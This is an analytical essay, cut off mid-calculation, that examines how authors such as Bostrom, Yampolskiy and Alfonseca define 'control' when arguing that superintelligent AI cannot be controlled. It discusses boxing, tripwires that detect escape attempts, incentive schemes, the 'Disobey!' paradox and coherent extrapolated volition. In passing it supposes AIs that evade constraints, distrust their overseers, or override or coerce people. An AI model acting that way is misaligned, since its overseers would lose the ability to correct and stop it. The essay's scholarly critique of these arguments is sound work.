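# Definitions of control in arguments that advanced AI is uncontrollable

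## What a definition of control has to settle

Much AI safety research is about control, meaning how people can keep an AI system from doing things they do not want, even when it is more capable than they are. Several authors argue that this is impossible for sufficiently advanced AI, and some offer proofs. However, they define "control" differently, so one author's proof can concern something that another would not call control.

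Control can mean the power to stop a machine, or it can mean knowing beforehand that the machine will do no harm. A technician who has a switch that always works but no idea what the machine will do next has only the first kind of control, and a better switch would not give her the second. Brian Clegg had the first kind in mind when he reviewed *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a passage quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, he doubted that the book gives enough thought to "ways you can pull the plug manually", including shutting down the power station if necessary. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concerns the second kind, and proves that no procedure can decide in advance, for every program, whether that program will harm people. This theorem is compatible with a plug that works, because being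 able to stop a program doesn't require predicting what it will do.

### Bostrom's control problem

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's book gave the debate much of its vocabulary, including the term "control problem" for the question of how the sponsor of a project to build a superintelligence can make sure it achieves the sponsor's goals.

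Bostrom treats this as what economists call a principal-agent problem. A summary of his chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies illustrates the idea with a house purchase. The buyer (the principal) hires someone (the agent) to view houses and negotiate the price. The agent wants his fee, won't have to live in the house, and can lie about how many places he viewed. An AI project contains two such problems. The first is the ordinary one of getting the engineers to serve the sponsors' interests. The second is the control problem proper, in which the engineers have to get a machine to serve their interests when it may become more capable than they are.

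Capability control, one of Bostrom's two families of remedies, limits what the AI can do. People can box the AI by cutting its physical and informational channels until only a teletype that prints yes or no remains. They can stunt it with slow hardware or poor data, or set tripwires that end the project when a detector registers an attempt to communicate, a jump in ability or a suspicious change in the AI's internal processing. Bostrom also counts incentives as capability control. In the version that IEET's summary calls most interesting, the AI values only cryptographic tokens that people hand out. The first token is worth 99% of all the utility the AI can ever have, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on, which leaves very little to gain from long-term plots. If defecting carries at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next token and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, an AI that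 maximises utility cooperates. Bostrom doubts that this would hold, since the AI might distrust the people who keep the tokens and take its own precautions.

The other family, motivation selection, shapes what the AI wants. Builders cannot simply count on a clever machine turning out kind: on a thesis of Bostrom's that Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarises, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) goes through four methods:

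- Direct specification means writing the rules in, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The trouble is vagueness. A robot under orders never to let a human come to harm might put everyone into an artificial coma.
- Domesticity means confining the AI's ambitions to some small task such as answering questions.
- Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out the standards that people would endorse after long thought.
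- Augmentation starts from a being whose motives are already good, probably a human, and raises its intelligence.

The two families define success differently. Under the first, an AI with murderous goals is under control if it is in a perfect box, while under the second, a benevolent AI is under control even with no box. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best. *Superintelligence 13* likens it to slowing down AI research, then partly withdraws the point, since a constrained AI might still be nearly as useful as a free one that shared our goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

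### Undecidable questions and the halting problem

Some of the impossibility proofs come from computer science and use its terms. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each member of some set of inputs, such as "is this whole number even?". An algorithm solves the problem if it finishes and gives the right answer for every input. A problem is decidable if some algorithm solves it and undecidable if none does.

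The halting problem is the famous undecidable case. Given the text of a program and an input for it, will the program ever finish? Here is a small program for which the answer is far from obvious:

> Go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on. For each one, look for two primes that add up to it. Stop at the first even number that has no such pair.

A program can check the even numbers in order from 4 and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It passes 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5) and continues. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, and the conjecture remained unproved for more than two and a half centuries. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. While it runs, an observer learns only that it has not stopped yet.

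Whether the Goldbach program halts is a hard question, but not an undecidable one. The program either halts or it doesn't, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer, even if nobody can tell which. A problem is undecidable only if it has infinitely many cases and no single algorithm gets all of them right.

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no algorithm meets this demand for halting. Suppose a checker H always finishes and is always right. We could then use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and asks H whether that program halts when fed its own text. D loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "loops". When D is fed its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so no such H can exist.

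The halting problem result shows that nobody can predict for every program whether it will halt, but, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, it does not rule out doing so for some programs. The blog post *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) says the problem is impossible in general, "but perhaps not in most examples that we care about", and mentions a project that has had good success in detecting whether a program can hang an operating system.

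### Five questions

Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and closely related problems. The definitions differ on five points, and anyone who defines control takes a position on all five, even if only by leaving some out.

1. Who controls? For Bostrom it is the project's sponsor. Other definitions name the operator, the user, the programmers or humanity as a whole, and these can easily want different things. Yampolskiy remarks that if a random user controls the AI, you do not.
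2. What do they control: actions, outcomes or goals? One definition in the collection requires only that AIs not "do nasty things", another that an AI not "want to do bad things". Yampolskiy's own four kinds of control, which run from nearly literal obedience to an AI that decides unasked what is good for a person, divide partly along this line.
3. When? Some definitions concern the precautions that programmers take before the system exists. Another concerns people's ability to "retain or regain control of a situation" once it is running. The technician with the switch has nothing but the second.
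4. Over which systems? At one extreme stands a "global" version that covers every advanced AI anyone might build. An argument against it that Yampolskiy reprints takes a few lines: start from an AI with a proof of safety, copy it, strip out the safety properties and spread the copy beyond recall. At the other extreme is a tic-tac-toe program, which Yampolskiy himself calls "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".
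5. How surely? Some authors want a guarantee. Others settle for systems that behave "broadly in line" with what their operators intend.

On this last scale, control is complete if it holds with certainty in every possible case, and partial if it covers only some outcomes, lasts only for some time, or allows some rate of failure.

### Moving the quantifiers

The strictest position on the last three questions is control before the run, over all programs, without exception. It fits into one sentence: there is one procedure that is right for all programs and all inputs. Let A stand for an algorithm, p for a program and x for an input, and let Right(A, p, x) mean that A finishes and states correctly whether p does harm when it runs on x. In logical notation, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all", the sentence is

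∃A ∀p ∀x Right(A, p, x)

An A of this kind is a decision procedure fixed in advance. Because A comes first in the formula, whoever writes it has to finish it before learning which program and input it will be given. Reordering the symbols, or replacing a "for all" with a "there is", changes the claim.

| Sentence | In words | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃A ∀p ∀x Right(A, p, x) | One checker is right about every program on every input | No |
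| ∀p ∃A ∀x Right(A, p, x) | Every program has its own checker, right on all of that program's inputs | No |
| ∀p ∀x ∃A Right(A, p, x) | Every single case has some checker that is right about it | Yes, trivially |
| ∃p ∃A ∀x Right(A, p, x) | At least one program has a checker that is right on all its inputs | Yes |

The second sentence is false because of universal programs, which take the text of any other program as input and imitate it. A checker that was right on all the inputs of one universal program would in effect be a checker for every program. The third is true for the same trivial reason as with the Goldbach program. One machine always prints "harmful" and another always prints "harmless", so in any given case one of them is right.

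The fourth is closest to what an engineer needs, because she has to find one useful program she can vouch for, not judge every program that anyone could write. The tic-tac-toe player makes the sentence true, but the undecidability of the general problem does not settle whether anything as capable as a superintelligence could take its place. Alfonseca and colleagues think nothing that capable could. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works for highly restricted classes of software such as train scheduling. But they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must run on a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what people will want to build and does not follow from their theorem.

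A definition can also keep the quantifiers and weaken "Right". It could allow A to err with some small probability. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves expect that in the best case people will have to live with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Or it could require that A never clear a harmful program but allow it to reject harmless ones. A procedure that rejects everything meets this standard, so the standard is attainable, and the remaining question is how many useful programs a better procedure could let through.

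### How a definition can decide an argument

An argument is circular when one of its premises already states the conclusion, perhaps in other words, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise. Yampolskiy quotes an author who says superhuman intelligences are "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints created by human designers". An argument that uses this definition to prove that humans cannot constrain such intelligences is circular.

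Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues in ten numbered steps, and the circularity is harder to see. His first premise is that a superintelligence is essentially more intelligent than all humans. His fifth is that anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. Together these entail that no human can limit one. But the fifth premise already rules out control by anything less intelligent than a superintelligence. A reader who suspects that people might manage to control a machine more intelligent than themselves doubts exactly this premise. Rudnick says he has good reasons for it, and the strength of his argument depends on those reasons, because the other nine steps add little.

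Equivocation is a different fault, in which a word has a strict sense in the proof and an everyday sense in the conclusion. A reader may see a proof that complete control is unattainable and conclude that brakes, switches and supervisors are useless. The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. The abstract uses the terms "total" and "strict" containment and the text allows for a small error rate, but the title, which more people will see, has no such qualifier.

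Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem is not solvable because the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, never AI that is 100% safe. Going from "not perfectly" to "not at all" is a large step, and he takes it openly by adding the premise that, where the survival of humanity is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He therefore avoids equivocation, but his argument depends mostly on a claim about how much risk is bearable, which no result in computability theory can support.

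The conclusion of every theorem follows from the definitions, so this is not an objection to any of these proofs. The notes titled *Gödel's Theorem* describe mathematicians' axioms as "propositions it is convenient or amusing to start from", and whatever follows from them holds for anything with the properties they specify. Turing's theorem follows from the definition of an algorithm, but it is not circular, because a person can accept that definition without suspecting the theorem. A critic of a theorem about control would do better to argue that real AI systems lack the properties in the definition, or that those properties are not the ones people need for their safety.

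### Two uses of "impossible"

The word "impossible" is also ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, distinguished two uses of it in the essay *On Doing the Impossible*: a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had only ever used the word in the second sense, and several problems he had called impossible later looked merely very hard. Yampolskiy quotes the distinction and says he is seeking the first kind. Rudnick means that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence, which is a stronger claim than physical impossibility.

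A proof of the first kind is permanent, but it applies only where its axioms hold. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* gives the example of dividing any given angle into three equal parts. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that this is impossible with only a straightedge and a compass. The problem can be solved with slightly different tools, such as a ruler with two marks on it, but that doesn't contradict Wantzel's theorem, which doesn't cover marked rulers.

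In a passage that Yampolskiy reprints, Yudkowsky also sketches what it would take to prove that AI with stable goals is impossible. The proof would have to show either that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times with knowable stability and a "bounded low cumulative failure probability", or that nobody can tie its decisions equally reliably to the results its programmers intended. Such a proof would be much harder to find than a proof that perfect verdicts do not exist, because it would have to rule out even systems with a small chance of failure. It would therefore also count against people who never asked for perfection.

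## Explicit control and the order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy collected definitions of the control problem to build his own, as the AI researcher Shane Legg and colleagues had done for "intelligence". He defines the problem as the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), keeps this question and nearly all of the 2020 text.

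The question has two requirements, safety and control, which Yampolskiy explained in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). By his account, people are in control if humanity can undo any change that happens, and safe if the AI does not threaten their existence, torture them or otherwise leave them worse off.

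Yampolskiy considers the most difficult case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He compares this choice to the interest in worst cases in cryptography and complexity theory, and reasons that anyone who can control such a machine can also control any simpler one. That is plausible, but if the superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable, we can't conclude anything about weaker machines, which he leaves for future work.

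He argues that people cannot be 100% certain of having both safety and control under any of four kinds of control. At best, they can trade some of one for some of the other.

### A car told to stop

Yampolskiy illustrates the four kinds with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. It takes orders nearly literally, as he thinks Siri and similar assistants do.
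- Under implicit control, the car still follows the order but uses some common sense about how, and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control, the car infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, the car does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym, having worked out that exercise would do the passenger good.

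Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, describe the first three as layers. Implicit control adds common sense to literal obedience, and aligned control adds a guess about the person's intention. (Haider, another contributor to this debate, uses "explicit control" in a different sense.)

The example illustrates one argument against explicit control, that it can be dangerous even when it works perfectly. Yampolskiy began with this point when the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked for his arguments and proof. He compared direct orders to a genie's three wishes, which the wisher comes to regret, and then described the car braking in traffic at 65 miles an hour. The paper adds that human language is ambiguous and that a machine can fulfil the letter of an order in a way nobody wanted. These are good reasons not to want a literal-minded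 superintelligence, but they don't prove that one is impossible, so Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue for impossibility.

### The paradox

Suppose someone gives an AI under explicit control the order "Disobey!" Yampolskiy argues that the AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys, and is therefore uncontrolled.

He modelled this on the Liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Medieval logicians such as Buridan studied the puzzle at length, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, work on it has been integral to the development of modern mathematical logic. A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, gives a version in the form of an order, from the video game *Portal 2*: "New Mission: Refuse this Mission!"

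The word "disobey" by itself doesn't specify what the AI should disobey. For the argument to work, the order has to refer to itself, so let D be the order "Do not comply with D". The proof has four steps.

1. An AI is under complete explicit control only if it complies with every order that a person can give.
2. D is an order that a person can give. Complying with D means doing what D demands, and D demands that the AI not comply with D.
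3. Suppose the AI complies with D. Then it does what D demands, so it does not comply with D. This is a contradiction, so the AI does not comply with D.
4. There is therefore an order with which the AI does not comply, and it is not under complete explicit control.

Step 3 contains only half of the paradox. The other half is that if the AI does not comply with D, it is doing what D requires, and so it complies. The AI therefore complies with D exactly when it does not, and no behaviour satisfies the order.

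Yampolskiy says that an AI which disobeys the order violates it, which is true of any order. He leaves out that disobeying this particular order also complies with it. The omission makes his case look a little tidier than it is, because a defender of control could argue that an AI which ignores "Disobey!" has done as it was told.

What follows is that no agent can satisfy every order that someone might utter. With *a* for an agent, *o* for an order and ¬ for "not", the result is

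¬∃a ∀o Complies(a, o)

An agent that complies with every order except D is consistent with this formula. The proof gives no reason to think that any agent will fail to obey "stop", or any other order that does not refer to its own fulfilment.

The four steps don't depend on safety either, although Yampolskiy announces a proof that *safe* explicit control is impossible. An AI can fail to comply with D without hurting anybody. The AI's intelligence and ability to improve itself are also irrelevant, since a voice-operated kettle is as unable to comply with D as a superintelligence is. His choice of the worst case therefore makes no difference to the argument.

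In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the paper published in Daily Philosophy, Yampolskiy writes that paradoxical orders illustrate the impossibility of "full safe explicit control". This claim is defensible because it is limited to full control. But just before introducing the paradox, he writes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable", and an order that nobody could obey is not evidence for that broader claim.

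### An interface that rejects one order

Imagine a very simple car that can only stand or move, and a passenger who has three orders to choose from.

| Order | If the car stands | If the car moves |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | It complies | It does not comply |
| "Go" | It does not comply | It complies |
| "Disobey this order" | It complies exactly if it does not | It complies exactly if it does not |

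A car that stops when the passenger says "stop" and moves when she says "go" complies with two of the three orders, but no change to its engine or driving software can make it comply with the third, "Disobey!" However, the manufacturer can change the interface so that it accepts only "stop" and "go". Any other order then produces an error message, and the car continues what it was doing. The car now complies with every order the interface accepts.

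The passenger seems to lose no control when the car rejects the order "Disobey!", even if the rejection counts as disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an AI that refuses a user's request genuinely disobeys that user, even if the developers programmed the refusal. By this standard the car has disobeyed its passenger. But Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves define control as the ability of one system to influence another so as to achieve the states it desires. "Disobey!" doesn't specify any state beyond the two the car has, and the passenger can bring about either of those.

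Some researchers want machines to refuse certain orders for safety. Even then, according to research cited in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), an agent must be able to understand and obey orders before it can selectively override them.

Yampolskiy calls a tic-tac-toe program fully controllable, so he seems to accept the restricted standard in that case. Nobody can make the program comply with "Disobey!", because it accepts only moves as instructions. If the program is fully controllable despite this, the same limitation shouldn't count against the car.

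Such an interface is harder to build for an AI that takes orders in ordinary language, because a paradox can be spread over several orders. Suppose Ann orders the AI, "Comply with Bob's order", and Bob orders it, "Do not comply with Ann's order". If the AI complies with Ann's order, it must comply with Bob's, and so it must not comply with Ann's. If it doesn't comply with Ann's order, it has complied with Bob's, and so it has complied with Ann's after all. Neither order mentions itself, and each would be harmless alongside different orders, so a filter that examined orders one at a time would let both through.

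One remedy is to accept an order about other orders only if those other orders came earlier. No loop can then form, because each order can refer only to earlier ones, and every chain of references ends at an order about something else, such as the car. The passenger can still say "Forget what I just said", but she can no longer say "Ignore whatever I tell you after midnight", which she might sometimes have good reason to say. She therefore loses something under this remedy, but much less than control over the car.

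### Four-sided triangles and Gödel's theorem

Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from orders that simply can't be fulfilled, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". He says that following "Disobey!" forces the system to disobey an order. He is right that the two differ, because a machine that fails to comply with "Disobey!" has thereby done what the order demands, which is not true of a machine that fails to draw the triangle.

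But the difference doesn't affect his conclusion. If complete control requires a machine to comply with every order, then "draw a four-sided triangle" is enough to show, without any paradox, that nobody can have complete control. Hardly anyone would call a drawing program out of control for that reason. Ask Philosopher's *‘Ignore all rules’ paradox* (2016), a philosopher's answer to a reader's question, groups "Find me a square circle" and "Ignore all the rules" together as commands that nobody can obey because of their logical structure.

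In a footnote, Yampolskiy offers "disobey my orders" as a longer version of his order. This wording usually removes even the difference he relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Liar Paradox in Arabic and Islamic Philosophy* discusses a speaker who says "All my sayings are false". If she has also said something true, her statement is false and there is no paradox. Similarly, if a passenger says "stop", the car stops, and she then says "disobey all my orders", the car has not disobeyed all her orders because it obeyed the first. It has therefore failed to comply with the last one, which is an ordinary failure like the failure to draw the triangle.

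Yampolskiy also compares his order to the sentence at the centre of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a machine could list, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "These axioms do not prove this sentence". The axioms do not prove it, so it is true. Like D, it refers to itself and denies something of itself. But Gödel's sentence is not a paradox, because a sentence can be true without being provable from the axioms. D allows no similar distinction, because complying with an order is the same as doing what it demands.

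A more important difference is that mathematicians can't exclude Gödel's sentence by tightening the rules about which sentences to accept. It is really a statement about whole numbers, and a language that couldn't express it would be too weak for ordinary arithmetic. But the car's interface can reject "disobey" and still let the passenger stop and start the car as she likes.

Even where incompleteness is unavoidable, it does not invalidate any proof that mathematicians already have. In *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a LessWrong forum post summarising Yampolskiy's paper, von Wendt and Ellen make a similar point in his defence. They argue that incompleteness did not make mathematicians work any less, and that limits on control are no excuse for safety researchers to give up.

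### A proof that applies to everyone

Yampolskiy himself co-wrote a useful criticism of the proof. In a table of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the uncontrollability of AI as proven, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". Mathematicians call a case degenerate when it is at the edge of a definition, like a triangle whose three corners lie on one line. Here, the degenerate conditions are the self-referential paradoxes.

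They add that the proof covers only explicit control and that the status of implicit, aligned and delegated control needs more research. That result is much weaker than the paper's thesis, which covers all four kinds of control. Yampolskiy has a separate argument against delegated control, about whose values the machine would serve. The journal version came out in May 2022, after the survey, but repeats both the proof and the thesis almost word for word.

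Brcic and Yampolskiy also observe that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to put under explicit control, including humans. A soldier can't comply with "Disobey this order" any more than a machine can, yet armies still function. Legal systems also rely on commands and produce paradoxes. In the preface to the print edition of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber reports that in law these paradoxes "come and go without much notice".

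Finally, they say, the proof holds for attempted self-control. A woman who resolves to break this very resolution can't keep it, so by the definition behind the proof she is not in control of herself. Neither is anybody else, since anyone could make the same resolution. But by self-control we usually mean something like the ability to leave the last biscuit on the plate, and the definition doesn't distinguish people who can do this from people who always finish the packet.

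Brcic and Yampolskiy call this result counter-intuitive. They take it as a sign that researchers need to formalise explicit control and disentangle its assumptions, and that any better notion of control should at least settle whether people can control themselves. A defender of the proof who keeps the definition must accept that "uncontrollable" also describes kettles, soldiers and the most disciplined person alive, so its being true of superintelligence is no cause for alarm. Restricting the definition to orders that some behaviour could satisfy would make the word alarming again, but the paradox would then no longer show that anything is uncontrollable.

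A reader who replied to von Wendt and Ellen complained that the arguments were "primarily about grossly non-central semantics". That seems right about the paradox but less fair to the paper as a whole. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields, which do not depend on the "Disobey!" paradox.

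### Two people in one car

Yampolskiy himself suggests the best defence of the proof when he describes "Disobey!" as just one example from a family of contradictory orders. Something similar happened with Gödel's theorem. Gödel constructed his unprovable sentence for the proof, but in 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement about finite sets that the standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove either, and it does not refer to itself. If ordinary orders turned out to be impossible for any agent to obey, nobody could dismiss the problem as a trick with words.

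There are such orders if we consider more than one at a time. SciTechDaily's coverage of Yampolskiy's later work reported that he objects to obedient machines because of conflicting orders, misinterpretation and malicious use. Suppose Ann and Bob are in the same car, and Ann says "stop" while Bob says "go". Each order is sensible, and the car could obey either one but not both. An interface that rejects paradoxes doesn't help, because there is no paradox to reject. So nothing can be under the complete explicit control of two people who disagree. This is as certain as the result about D and matters far more, since people often disagree.

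However, the conflict arises because Ann and Bob want incompatible things from one car, and it would arise in a car without a computer too. Many driving-school cars have a second brake pedal so that the instructor can overrule the pupil. A self-driving car could have an equivalent rule, for example that Ann's orders take precedence over Bob's, or that "stop" takes precedence over "go". If Ann takes precedence, the car can obey all her orders, and Bob's whenever they don't conflict with hers, so Ann has complete control even though Bob does not.

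Deciding who takes precedence is harder when the controller is humanity, as in Yampolskiy's statement of the problem. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that after any election about half the people are miserable. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no voting method can turn individual rankings into a collective one and keep every property we would want. The theorem limits how fair a collective order can be, but a group can still issue one, and a machine can obey it even if the vote was unfair. Yampolskiy also asked in the same interview only that humanity be in control "perhaps as a whole, not as individuals", so he doesn't require the machine to obey everyone.

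A single person can also give conflicting orders. Suppose Ann tells her car "Don't stop, whatever I tell you later", and an hour later says "stop". If the later order takes precedence, she can never bind the car in advance, and if the earlier one does, she can't change her mind. An owner who worries about thieves would like the car to stick to its first instructions, while one who worries about her own mistakes would like it to follow the latest. No design gives an owner both powers in full. This is a real limit on explicit control that doesn't depend on self-reference, though Ann can still have a car that stops and goes when she tells it to.

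These rules determine whose order counts, but they don't make explicit control safe. If that order is "stop", the car will still brake in the middle of the highway.

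## Implicit, aligned and delegated control

A car that brakes in fast traffic because somebody said "stop" needs better judgement. Yampolskiy's other three kinds of control, implicit, aligned and delegated, provide it by leaving progressively more to the machine, which decides everything under delegated control. Yampolskiy argues against delegated control at some length and discusses implicit and aligned control in a few sentences.

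### The argument against delegated control

He says many researchers want an AI to act as an "ideal advisor", which works out what is good for people and so avoids problems with ambiguous or malicious orders. He argues against putting such an advisor in charge.

1. Under delegated control, the AI acts on its own view of what is best for people.
2. By definition, an ideal adviser has better values than ours, and therefore different ones. If its values were the same, it would not be very useful.
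3. An AI that acts on these values serves the wishes of an improved later humanity that it has extrapolated from the present one. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the later one H10000000.
4. H0 would not accept the values of H10000000. The AI must therefore force them on present people, or replace present people with others who hold them.
5. As long as the AI's values differ from ours, we are neither in control nor safe.
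6. Under delegated control, present people are therefore neither in control nor safe.

Unlike the "Disobey!" paradox, this argument concerns a machine that somebody might want to build. Yampolskiy directs the argument at one proposal, and steps 3 and 4 make little sense without knowing that proposal.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a superintelligence should do, assuming its builders already knew how to make it do what they intended. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him.

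For humanity as a whole, the AI would carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. Fred's boxes illustrate knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

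The third condition covers wishes that people would rather not have. For example, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also hopes to become a person who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The fourth condition accounts for how people change in each other's company, so the AI should not extrapolate each person as if they lived alone.

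The volition is "coherent" where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and the AI acts only where they do. This differs from a majority vote because a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how far an extrapolation goes beyond the actual person's views. It is short if the person would readily agree once somebody explained, medium if they would need a long education first, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. The greater the distance, the less the AI may do, and distance weakens positive instructions sooner than warnings. If there were an 80% probability that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, Yudkowsky thinks that would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everybody's life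 with them. If people's wishes turn out too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, the young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

The LessWrong wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as it was published, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki article with several editors, Yudkowsky still recommends the idea to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. In this version, the AI does roughly what "currently existing humans" would want if they knew everything it knew and could think as fast.

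### Knowing more without wanting something else

Fred is a counterexample to step 2. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance the diamond is in box A, while his helper has looked and knows it is in box B. Both value the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, so the expected value of a box is the probability that it holds the diamond.

| | Expected value of box A | Expected value of box B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
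| Fred | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| The helper | 0 | 1 | B |

Fred and his helper have the same values but make opposite choices, and the helper's advice is worth a diamond to Fred. An adviser that shares our values can therefore be very useful if it knows more than we do. The banana example shows the same for an adviser that only thinks better than we do. So the definition of an ideal adviser doesn't require its values to differ from ours.

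The example of Steve supports Yampolskiy better. Fred wants Steve dead, but the extrapolated Fred does not, for reasons that go beyond having more information. Because Yudkowsky's proposal refers to the people we wish we were, it allows the AI to act on values other than those we have now. These values are not quite foreign, since Fred's own wish to be free of hatred counts against the murder. Still, step 2 may be true of this one proposal, but Yampolskiy's conclusion about all delegated control requires it to be true of every adviser worth having.

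Step 5 is also too strong, because two sets of values can differ without conflicting. Yampolskiy reprints a definition by Worley under which an AI is aligned if its ranking of outcomes is compatible with humanity's. Such an AI may still have preferences about things that people are indifferent to, such as how it writes parts of its own code when the choice doesn't affect its behaviour. Step 5 implies that people would be unsafe with this AI merely because it has those preferences.

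In step 4, Yampolskiy argues that H0 would never accept a quick change to the values of H10000000, so the AI would have to rewire or replace everybody. That would follow if the AI had to make people agree with the extrapolated humanity, which is a model inside the AI of what people would want under certain conditions. Making such a model doesn't change the people it describes. When the helper hands over box B, he has imagined a better-informed Fred, but the old Fred is still there and now has a diamond. The AI might equally find that the extrapolated people want present people to develop at their own pace.

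It might also find something much worse. Yampolskiy thinks an enhanced humanity would probably adopt a value such as antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into the world, and die out as a result. He gives no evidence that this is likely, though he cites a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a benevolent superintelligence concludes that future conscious beings would be better off never existing. However, Metzinger's machine reaches this conclusion through its own philosophy and dismisses the human attachment to existence as a bias. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rules would need very wide agreement before steering humanity towards any such outcome, and it would have to discount wishes that present people find incomprehensible. This is reassuring only if its builders can get the rules to work.

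Only the argument's point about control remains. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary life, Fred settles the matter by replying "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." But he thinks genies call for different precautions. He considers giving Fred a genie that would grant a fatal wish because Fred had told it to stop talking back hardly better than murdering him. In Yudkowsky's scheme, people's extrapolated selves hold the main power to say "stop." Yampolskiy is therefore right that coherent extrapolated volition does not provide control, if control means that the decisions of present people prevail.

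### Who acts, who sets the aim and who can take the power back

Yampolskiy also has a more general objection, which would apply to any AI that makes decisions for people. "AI in control means that humans are not", he writes, and handing over decisions "effectively removes all control from humans". On this view, whatever control one party has, the other lacks. His definition of delegated control already ends with the statement that the AI is in control, so given this premise it follows without further argument that people are not.

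Yet people often delegate to one another and don't usually think that they have lost control. Suppose a woman gives her savings to a fund manager and tells him that she wants a steady income and no tobacco shares. He buys and sells as he thinks best, without asking her, but she can dismiss him and move her money elsewhere. "Control" could refer to choosing the aim, making the decisions or being able to end the arrangement, and one party need not hold all three powers.

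| | Who acts? | Who sets the aim? | Who can take the power back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | The fund manager | The owner | The owner, after a period of notice |
| An operation | The surgeon | The patient | The patient, except under anaesthetic |
| The car that stops at the gym | The car | The car | The example leaves this open |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI | People as the AI extrapolates them | Mainly the extrapolated people |

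As the third row shows, the gym example leaves out whether the passenger can overrule the car. She loses very little if she can say "No, take me home" and the car does so, but a great deal if the doors stay locked until she has done half an hour on the treadmill. Both cars fit the description of a machine that doesn't wait for orders, but only the second is a reason for alarm.

Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as influence towards the states one desires, and control in this sense is not exclusive either. Their definition relates two systems, A and B, and allows each to have some influence over the other. For example, the owner influences the manager through her instructions and the threat of dismissal, and the manager influences her through his reports.

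Control of this sort comes in degrees, and in simple cases we can calculate them. Let *r* be the largest share of the fund that the manager can lose in a week. Let *t* be the number of weeks before the owner notices a loss, and *u* the number she then needs to get her money back. Her greatest possible loss is about

r × (t + u)

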